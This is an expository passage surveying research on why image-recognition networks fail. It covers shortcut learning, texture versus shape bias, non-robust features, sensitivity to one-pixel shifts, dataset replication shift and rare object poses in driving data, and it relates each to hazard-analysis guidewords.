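A network can fail on a sharp daylight image because it learned to predict the label from the wrong part of the picture. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there, but had learned little about pneumonia itself.

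### What makes a cue a shortcut

A rule has overfitted if it gives the right answers on the training images but not on new images from the same distribution. A shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, also works on those new images and fails only when the distribution changes, whereas the intended rule still works after the change. "Shortcut" can also mean the cue that such a rule depends on. A cue c is a shortcut for a label y if P(y | c) is well above chance in the training distribution but drops under conditions in which people would still label the images the same way.

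The group's demonstration used a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere. At least three rules fitted the training images, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the images indicated which rule people had in mind. The network's design also matters, since a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut.

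### Why training rewards shortcuts

Suppose a network must tell lorries from coaches, and the training set has equal numbers of each. Most of the lorries are white and most of the coaches are coloured, so colour points to the right label in 95 per cent of the images. The outline does so in only 85 per cent, because some vehicles are far away or partly hidden. If the two cues go wrong independently, 10,000 images divide as follows:

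| Colour | Outline | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,075 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,425 |
| Wrong | Right | 425 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 75 |

The cues disagree in 1,850 images, and colour is right in 77 per cent of those, so a network does best on this distribution by following colour whenever the two conflict. The optimal rule gives a cue that is right with probability p the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 for colour and 1.73 for the outline. With natural logarithms, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.42 for a network that uses only the outline, 0.20 with only colour, and 0.14 with both. Gradient descent lowers the penalty, so it pushes the weights towards colour.

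Now suppose the networks are used in a country where a vehicle's colour has nothing to do with its type. The network that uses both cues still follows colour whenever the two conflict, so it is right half the time, and its average penalty rises to 1.00. A network that gave both labels a probability of one half for every image would have a penalty of only 0.69. The network that uses only the outline is still right 85 per cent of the time.

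More images of the same kind would not help, because colour would still match the label in 95 per cent of them. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that real datasets usually contain many shortcuts, even when they are very large and varied. The engineers would first have to suspect colour, then add white coaches and coloured lorries until colour matched the label only half the time, which would reduce its weight to ln 1 = 0.

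If the outline were always right, a network that relied on it alone would eventually have the lowest penalty. But when several cues fit perfectly, as with the stars and moons, the penalty is the same whichever one the network uses. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research in which networks tended to learn easier features instead of those that make up the object. An extreme case is the "unlearnable example", a training image with noise added to make the training error small. Networks trained on such images perform very poorly on test data, probably because the noise is a shortcut.

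### The cue-conflict experiment

People recognise objects mainly by their shape. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) do the same. It used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The group reduced these categories to 16 everyday ones, such as cat, bottle and truck.

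They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. All four networks had classified all of these correctly. The group then combined them by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image but redraws it with the fine patterns of another. One of the 1,280 results was a cat with elephant skin, which ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 63.9 per cent. The human participants saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on an icon for one of the 16 categories. Their instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

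Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share matching the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. These figures exclude answers that matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

Their explanation was that ImageNet does not require a network to learn overall shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and unable to relate distant patches to one another, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9 per cent for ResNet-50. The group then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested both designs on these stylised images, the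 small-patch network scored 10.0 per cent and ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent.

After this training, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81 per cent of cue conflicts, up from 22 per cent. The architecture was the same, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the data. The stylised training also made the network more robust to almost every kind of image distortion tested, except blur.

The benefit for object detection is less clearly due to shape. A detector built on a network trained on both stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, scored 75.1 mAP50 on the Pascal VOC dataset, compared with 70.7 for the standard version. But a detector built on the network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, even though that network had a strong bias towards shape.

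### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the design of the cue-conflict test. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matched the "texture" may have been based on either of those. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have biased their answers towards shape.

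Their alternative was to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3 × 3 grid to break up the overall outline and a 6 × 6 grid to break up the parts of the object too. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges. To remove colour, they converted the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

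| Viewer | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
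| CLIP (vision transformer trained with text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training more than doubled what ResNet50 retained when the tiles were small, although some other convolutional networks remained fragile. Earlier studies had found vision transformers less biased towards texture than convolutional networks, but here the plain ViT's results were similar to those of the well-trained ResNet50. CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, came closest to people. The group suggests that the text led it to rely more on meaning than on surface detail, but CLIP also learned from different images, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

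### Why the two methods disagree

Both results can be true of the same network, because a cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two cues disagree, while a suppression test measures whether the network still classifies correctly without one of them. Suppose a network gives each category 2 points for matching texture and 1 point for matching shape. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it scores "elephant" at 2 and "cat" at 1, so a cue-conflict test would find a complete preference for texture. Smoothing away the skin texture leaves "cat" with 1 point and "elephant" with 0, so the network answers correctly and a suppression test would find no dependence on texture.

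Part of the dispute is about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a texture even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call some of the same information local shape. The small-patch network's good ImageNet score is consistent with either description.

The suppression test also did not weaken the cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the bilateral filter left about 52 per cent of the texture in a sample of images, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. The larger drop after shuffling could therefore reflect a stronger alteration. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, and some modern training methods use similar alterations, as the group acknowledges. However, when the group weakened two cues at once, networks did better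 with only shape left than with only texture, which supports the group's case.

Comparing people with networks on the same alteration is safer. Weakening texture reduced people's accuracy by about 2 per cent and the basic ResNet50's by about 20 per cent. This network seems to rely on texture more than people do, even if the claim that texture dominates its decisions was too strong. Some of its loss may be due to distribution shift, because filtered photographs look unlike the training images.

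Researchers still use the term "shape bias", for instance in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), but a high shape-bias score is not a safety argument. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier findings that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a network generalises, and that stylised training may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape.

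The cues a network relies on also depend on its task. ResNet50 relied more on colour when Burgert and colleagues trained it on medical images, and much more on texture when they trained it on aerial and satellite images. None of their datasets consisted of road scenes, so engineers will have to test a driving network to find out which cues it uses.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

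An analyst can at least name cues such as colour and texture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that standard datasets also contain patterns that predict the label very well but mean nothing to people. They called these patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can alter them. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer.

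In outline, the main experiment trained a new network only on altered, mislabelled images. A picture of a dog, for example, was altered slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat", though a person would still see a dog. The new network was tested on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, and its performance carried over well, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real cats, so the alterations must have contained something that real cat pictures also contain.

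*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this training set. In the first, only the non-robust features predicted the new label. In the second, the visible object also predicted it, but misleadingly, as if every dog were labelled "cat". Networks learned the non-robust features even in the second version. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from a training set. Networks trained on what was left were less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images. The non-robust features had been contributing to the ordinary test score, just as colour does in the example of the lorries and coaches.

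This account is still influential. *Ignition Phase* (2025) attributes vulnerability to adversarial examples primarily to over-reliance on non-robust features. But *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that the theory leaves out a second kind of adversarial example, which it calls an adversarial bug. A bug exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

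Networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features, which would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. A list of hazards for a dataset could therefore include these features in principle, but not bugs, because retraining might remove a bug or move it elsewhere.

"Invisible to people" also needs some qualification. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses experiments in which participants guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly much more often than chance. People may therefore notice more in some of these images than their own labels suggest, although guessing a machine's answer from a short list is much easier than predicting the failure in advance.

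### Which guidewords could prompt a cue conflict

CV-HAZOP treats texture as a physical parameter. It can be the pattern on an object's surface, the pattern a light source projects, or a pattern in a medium, such as one caused by water waves. The stereo algorithms that Zendel and colleagues tested had trouble with too little texture. In a cue conflict, there is plenty of clear texture, but it belongs to the wrong class.

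A few rows of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* do treat surface properties as evidence that can mislead. Entry 455, the one for an unexpected surface, gives the consequence as "Texture is a misleading object property". Entry 446 has a similar warning about more texture than expected, and entry 434 about colour. These object rows come closer to describing a shortcut than anything under the algorithm's models. An analyst could develop them, and several others, into test images:

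| Entry | Guideword and parameter | Image it could prompt | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | Other than, object texture | A car wrapped in a printed brick pattern | Which label brick predicts in training, and whether the network follows surface or outline |
| 434 | Other than, object spectrum | A white coach | Whether colour separated the classes in training |
| 102 | More, light-source texture | A striped pattern of light on a pedestrian | Which labels stripes predict |
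| 310 | More, object size | A moon as large as a star | Whether size separated the classes in training |
| 281 | As well as, object position | A star where moons usually appear | Where each class appeared in training |

The guidewords can therefore lead to the right kind of image, and for the stars and moons they would have exposed the shortcut. But they also lead to many other images. With 16 categories, there are 240 ways to put the texture of one on the shape of another, and the entry does not identify the pairs that matter. An analyst could narrow them down by counting which surfaces go with which labels in the training set, but the counts show only that a shortcut is available. Whether the network took it depends on the design and the training, and finding out requires running the network on altered images. A precise entry for this hazard would thus record the result of a cue-conflict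 or suppression test, with the guideword serving only to suggest the test.

Entry 1,225 is probably the closest the catalogue comes to covering patterns that people cannot see. It applies "as well as" to the quality of the camera's electronics, giving different levels of image noise in training and in use. The stated risk is "Misdetections due to 'wrong' learning". If one camera had taken most of the lorry pictures and another most of the coach pictures, the noise could predict the label, much as the metal token did in the X-rays. The worry is realistic, because Torralba and Efros, whose work Zendel and colleagues cite, trained classifiers that could identify which dataset an image came from. An analyst who reads entry 1,225 can photograph the same vehicles with a different camera and see whether the answers change, without knowing what the pattern looks like. The catalogue has no comparable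 prompt for non-robust features of the objects themselves, because the analyst would have to vary a property that nobody has identified.

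## Small translations and natural dataset shift

Cue-conflict pictures are deliberately odd, but networks can also change their answers on ordinary photographs after alterations most people would not notice, such as a one-pixel shift. Accuracy drops, too, when researchers replace a test set with new photographs collected in nearly the same way.

### Moving a picture by one pixel

Engineers expected convolutional networks to cope with small shifts, because the same grids of weights slide over the whole image. Training on randomly placed crops also exposes the networks to objects at many positions. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested this expectation on six networks and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs.

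The experiments used four methods to make pairs of almost identical images. The first paired a random square crop of a photograph with the same crop shifted diagonally by one pixel, each then resized to the network's input size. The second shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and shifted it by one pixel. The third filled the background with colours continued from the photograph, and the fourth kept the photograph in place but made it one pixel larger.

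In the three network designs for which Azulay and Weiss list figures, the top answer changed for 5 to 14 per cent of images with ordinary crops, and for 11 to 29 per cent when photographs were shrunk and placed on a black background. Nobody had searched for shifts that would fool the network, as an adversary would. Some of the changes were surely between close candidates, since ImageNet has many similar categories. For ResNet50 with ordinary crops, the probability of the original top answer moved by only 4 to 6 percentage points on average, but it dropped abruptly for individual photographs.

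### How a feature can vanish between samples

If every layer computed its output at every position, a shifted image would produce the same responses in shifted places, and the sum of those responses would stay the same. Most networks save computation by subsampling, or keeping only some positions. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second one.

Suppose a layer responds only when a headlight is exactly in the middle of its grid, producing a single spike in a row of eight positions. The table shows what a stride of 2 does to that spike, first without blurring and then with it.

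| Step | Spike at position 4 | Spike at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |
| Blur the original responses instead | 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 |
| Keep positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 (total 0.5) | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 (total 0.5) |
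| Subtract 0.3 and set negative values to 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0 (total 0.2) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (total 0) |

Without blurring, the headlight disappears when it moves by one position, because a lone spike changes too quickly for samples taken at every second position to capture it. This is aliasing, the sampling error that also causes false stripe patterns in camera images.

The problem grows with each strided layer. After two layers with a stride of 2, only shifts by a multiple of four pixels are certain to leave the responses intact. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, the strides multiply to 60, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts is certain to leave them intact. When they trained classifiers on the outputs of early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose with depth. A small network without subsampling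 was completely stable and about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, but this design needs too much computation for large images.

Averaging over all positions at the end of a network does not eliminate sensitivity to small translations, because a feature lost in an earlier layer can't contribute to the average. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that this averaging made networks much more stable but left a periodic pattern of sensitivity.

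### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before sampling it. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) built this into existing networks. The main obstacle was max-pooling, a common step that keeps the largest value in each small group. With groups of two, the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifted by one position it becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's version takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then discards positions. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are much closer to each other.

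ResNet50 gave the same answer to two random shifts of an ImageNet photograph 89.2 per cent of the time. Blurring raised this to 91.3 per cent and raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent. The accuracy gain surprised Zhang, since blurring removes detail. The gain in stability was modest, however, and Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of networks with blurring about 15 per cent of the time for shrunken photographs.

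The last row of the table shows why. After sampling, a network adds a learned constant to each response and sets negative values to zero. This step can remove a response spread over two positions but keep one concentrated in a single position. Blurring would be enough if the rest of the network were linear, but in a real network the result also depends on the learned weights. *UNet-AF* (2026), which presents an alias-free version of a common encoder-decoder network, cites earlier work that identified this step as another source of aliasing.

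Training could in principle compensate for this by producing smoother filters, but the usual objective rewards correct answers on the training images and has no term for stability. When Zhang made the blur trainable as well, accuracy on CIFAR-10 held but stability fell. Azulay and Weiss also found that networks were stable mainly on pictures that resembled their training images. ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test photographs very similar to the training set, but it did so nearly 30 per cent of the time for the least similar ones, even with ordinary crops.

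### Newer networks

Many remedies guarantee stability only for cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side reappears on the other. A camera that turns slightly instead loses one column of the scene and gains a new one. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested such realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always keeping the object in view. They recorded whether the network's label changed. They also used the network's internal description of each picture to find the closest match among 1,300 other images of the same class, and checked whether the shift changed that match.

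| Network | Label changed, random one-pixel shift | Label changed, worst one-pixel shift | Closest match changed, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP (trained on two billion image-text pairs) | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 (large pretrained vision transformer) | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC (designed to withstand cyclic shifts) | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
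| DINOv2 with crop selection | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a significant change for about 40 per cent of images, refers to the last column. Readers could easily mistake it for the rate of wrong labels, which is far lower. Very large training sets were neither necessary nor sufficient for stability, since ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet alone, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 and much more stable than OpenCLIP.

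Crop selection is Shifman and Weiss's own remedy, and it needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift the same crop usually still wins, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. The method can fail only when the winning crop lies near the edge. If the picture is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide and the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the choice is at least

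((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For a 224-pixel picture, a 140-pixel crop and a one-pixel shift, this is 91 per cent. The smaller crop leaves out part of the picture, which lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent.

Vision transformers also subsample. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) show in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. They rebuilt a transformer with filtering at each sampling step and a form of attention whose output shifts with the image. The share of images that kept the same label after a random cyclic shift rose from 91.4 to 99.5 per cent. Accuracy barely changed (82.0 and 81.8 per cent), but the network needed more computation. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) used pictures of coloured grids and found that a cell's colour was harder to recover from the network's internal representation when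 the cell straddled a patch boundary.

The effect of translation on average scores can be tiny. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averaged the output of a DINOv3 segmentation network over four positions of the patch grid. This raised the mIoU on Cityscapes only from 52.9 to 53.5 and took about four times as long to run. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a cyclic shift lowered DINOv2's segmentation score on another dataset from 76.2 to 76.0 per cent.

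A model's average accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images cyclically and put the same multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. A shift changed 6.2 per cent of the answers, and 16.8 per cent of images had at least one changed answer. There were 694 changes from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, which nearly cancel out. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

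Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) found similar rates in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. Cyclic shifts of up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 11 to 24 per cent of images in five open models, 19 per cent in a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 17 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions came from a benchmark that pairs each question with two images needing different answers, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use. Still, scale and broader training have not removed the problem from any of the models tested.

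### What a sampling analysis could have found

Zendel and colleagues applied the sampling theorem to the camera. A strided layer samples the information again at a later stage. An analyst who applied the guideword "less" to that second sampling could have predicted that small features would appear and disappear as an object moves. Azulay and Weiss point out that Simoncelli and colleagues had warned in 1992, well before CV-HAZOP appeared in 2015, that convolution with subsampling does not give true translation invariance.

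The resulting entry would be unusually good because it would give a cause that the analyst can identify from the network's design and a precise test. The test is to shift a picture by each offset up to the total stride and compare the outputs. For a detector, the correct boxes move with the picture. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) recommends comparing all predicted boxes, including false ones on the background.

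This therefore shows that guidewords can capture some failures on clear images. The image contains everything a person needs, and the information is lost inside the algorithm, which the information-flow model covers. But the analysis does not predict how often answers will change or for which images, because that depends on the weights and on how closely an image resembles the training images.

It is uncertain how much this matters on the road. Objects shift slightly between frames of a car's camera, so a wrong answer might last for only a frame or two, and software that tracks objects over time could compensate. Small, distant objects are more worrying, since shrunken photographs produced the highest rates. A detector trained on many distant pedestrians would probably do better than a classifier trained mostly on close-ups.

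### Rebuilding a test set

Shifting a photograph leaves its content almost unchanged. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with entirely different photographs, but tried to keep everything else the same. They used the original sources and labelling instructions. They took the 10,000 new ImageNet photographs from the photo site Flickr, and chose ones from about the same years as the old ones because objects such as cars and mobile phones have changed since then.

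Every network they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. Across networks, the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By the second formula, a network with 70 per cent accuracy on the old ImageNet images scores about 57.5 per cent on the new ones, and a network with 80 per cent scores about 68.6 per cent. The better network loses fewer points, and the ranking of networks stays almost the same.

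To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rate into three parts. Let S be the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. If L is a network's error rate, then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The last part is chance variation in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 images, it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, so it can't explain the drop. The first part is the effect of researchers tuning their networks to the old test set over nearly a decade of reuse. Tuning is probably not the main cause, because later networks had been through more rounds of it and yet lost less accuracy than earlier ones. That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two distributions, even though the group had tried hard to avoid one.

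### Whether the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Researchers then disputed how much of the drop came from the selection method.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to a statistical error in how the new images were selected. Recht's group had matched old and new images by selection frequency, the share of paid workers who agreed that a photograph showed its label. With only a few workers per photograph, this share is a noisy estimate. If eight out of ten workers accept a photograph from a pool of mostly poor candidates, it probably got a lucky score, and a larger panel would accept it less often. Photographs picked this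 way are therefore less clear, on average, than their scores suggest. After correcting for this error, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet remained unexplained.

The correction weakens the case that networks fail on new images that are just as easy for people, because many of the new photographs were probably less clear to people too. But the correction doesn't make the old test scores safer to rely on, since a small, unintended change in how people chose the images lowered a network's score by about ten points.

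Another benchmark, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), changed the images on purpose. Paid workers photographed household objects at home, following instructions on orientation, background and viewpoint. Networks did 40 to 45 per cent worse than on ImageNet. An analyst could have identified all three changes with guidewords, since each concerns a named property, whereas Recht's group had not set out to change any property.

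### New cities and new cameras

A car in a new city meets the same sort of natural shift on a larger scale. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) measures the effect on SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a planned path. The network was trained only on the Boston recordings in the nuScenes driving dataset, then tested on recordings from three districts of Singapore. Its average path error rose from 0.61 metres in Boston to between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in Singapore, and its collision rate rose from 0.01 per cent to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. Letting the network adapt while in use recovered 10 to 36 per cent of the lost path accuracy.

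These figures don't show that the network's perception failed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact. Traffic in Singapore, for example, keeps to the left. A planner trained only on Boston driving could detect every car correctly there and still choose a bad path.

*CityGen* (2026) proposes a benchmark that could separate these causes. It trains networks on Singapore only, tests them in Boston, and scores detection, segmentation and planning separately. It also compares each network with one trained on both cities. If Boston were simply harder, both networks would do badly there, so the gap between their scores measures the effect of training only on Singapore. The usual nuScenes test can't reveal this gap because it uses both cities for training and testing.

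A new camera is easier to describe than a new city because the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has entries for a camera's optics and electronics. An analyst can use them to ask what a different lens, resolution or noise level would do. A different resolution changes the size in pixels of every object, and in the one-pixel tests, making a photograph one pixel larger changed some networks' answers.

### What a guideword could name

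Applying the guideword "more" to particles in the air gives fog, which someone can photograph. Boston and Singapore differ in hundreds of small ways, and the combination can be new to a network even when no single parameter is far from normal. Applying "where else" to the camera's position might lead an analyst to think of another city. The analyst could then test the system by driving there and measuring the result, but would have no reason to expect any particular error.

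Guidewords may be more useful here if analysts apply them to the collection of data instead of the scene. This process has parameters too, and unlike the appearance of a street, someone decided what most of them should be:

| Guideword | Parameter of data collection | Possible deviation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where else | Place | Training images from Boston, use in Singapore | Leave one city out of training |
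| Before | Date | Training images older than current car designs | Collect new test images every year |
| Less | Agreement among annotators | Test images less clear than the training images | Compare accuracy at equal agreement |
| Other than | Camera | Another model of camera in use | Record the same streets with both |

The third row comes closest to the ImageNet dispute, and it also shows the limit of the method. Recht and colleagues had already considered agreement among annotators and matched their images for it. The error came from imprecise measurement of that agreement, and finding it took a statistical analysis.

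## Rare appearances of known classes in driving data

A network can fail on a familiar street because one object there looks unlike the training examples of its class. The network has labels for lorries, people and cars, but its training data may not include a lorry on its side, a person in a carnival costume or a car rolling backwards behind a tow truck. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, call such cases the "intra-class long-tail" in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022).

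### Rare, unknown and hard objects

An overturned lorry has a correct label, so it is not enough for a network to decline to answer when shown one. Declining is the best a network with three labels can do when shown the cow, because none of its labels is correct.

Whether an object is a rare example of a known class or belongs to an unknown class depends on the label set. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets do not contain because nobody foresaw them. A network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. This is correct if the engineers count riders as pedestrians, since the rider is then a rare example of a known class. But if they want to track riders separately because riders move faster, the network has misclassified an object from an unknown class.

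Jiang and colleagues also distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A hard object, such as a car almost hidden behind another, stays ambiguous however many examples the network is trained on, while a rare object only lacks examples. This is close to the difference between lost and misused information. To separate the two kinds of object in practice, the group trained five detectors of the same design from different starting weights and looked for vehicles on which their outputs differed. Vehicles longer than 7 metres made up 13.7 per cent of this selection, compared with 2.6 per cent of a random one. When the group discarded distant objects and those with few lidar points (lidar measures distances with a laser), the share of long vehicles rose to 24.6 per cent. A good deal of the difference between the detectors' outputs therefore came from objects that were difficult to sense.

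### Why rare variants add up

Suppose there are 10,000 variants, and a car meets each one once in 10 million km on average. The car then meets some variant every 1,000 km on average. A training set recorded over a million km has a 90 per cent chance (e^−0.1) of missing a particular variant, so it lacks about 9,000 of the 10,000. Doubling the recordings still leaves about 8,200 absent. Real variants differ in frequency, but the example shows why Abrecht and colleagues worry about heavy tails, where probability falls too slowly for the rarest events to be ignored. They add that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one.

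Testing runs into the same numbers. A variant that turns up once per 100,000 km yields about ten encounters in a million km. Suppose the network detects all ten. If its true miss rate is m and the encounters are independent, the chance of ten detections in a row is (1 − m)¹⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A system with a perfect record could thus still miss a quarter of all such objects. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes 299 encounters without a miss, or about 30 million km. Counting frames instead of encounters does not help much, because fifty frames of the same wheelchair user are far from being fifty independent tests.

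### Familiar objects in strange poses

With computer graphics, testers can render a lorry at any angle instead of waiting for that view to appear in driving data. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects that belong to ImageNet classes and occur in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They rendered each object against a plain background and tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network of the time, on the pictures. It recognised 83 per cent of the objects in ordinary views. When they chose rotations and positions at random, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09 per cent of pictures.

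That figure is easy to misread because the random positions included distant ones, where the object is small, and the correct answers clustered near the camera. But rotation alone also mattered a great deal. When the object started in a pose the network had classified correctly, a change in pitch of about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error. Lighting mattered much less. Accuracy was low in bright, medium and dark settings, so an analyst who varied only the lighting would have seen the network fail without learning why.

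Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9 and tested them on other networks. Two more ImageNet classifiers got more than 99 per cent of them wrong, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, failed on 75.5 per cent. The result supports a catalogue entry for unusual orientation because the failures were not limited to one network.

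Retraining helped with the objects used for it, but did little for other objects of the same classes. Alcorn and colleagues added the strange poses, such as a bus seen from below, to one classifier's training data. Its error rate on new poses of the same 30 objects dropped from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but on seven other objects from those classes it remained at 89.2 per cent.

Engineers also cannot easily produce such training images, because they can recolour or crop a photograph but cannot rotate the object in it to show its underside. The alternatives, according to *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), are to collect a very large number of real images or build a large library of good 3D models, which did not exist at the time.

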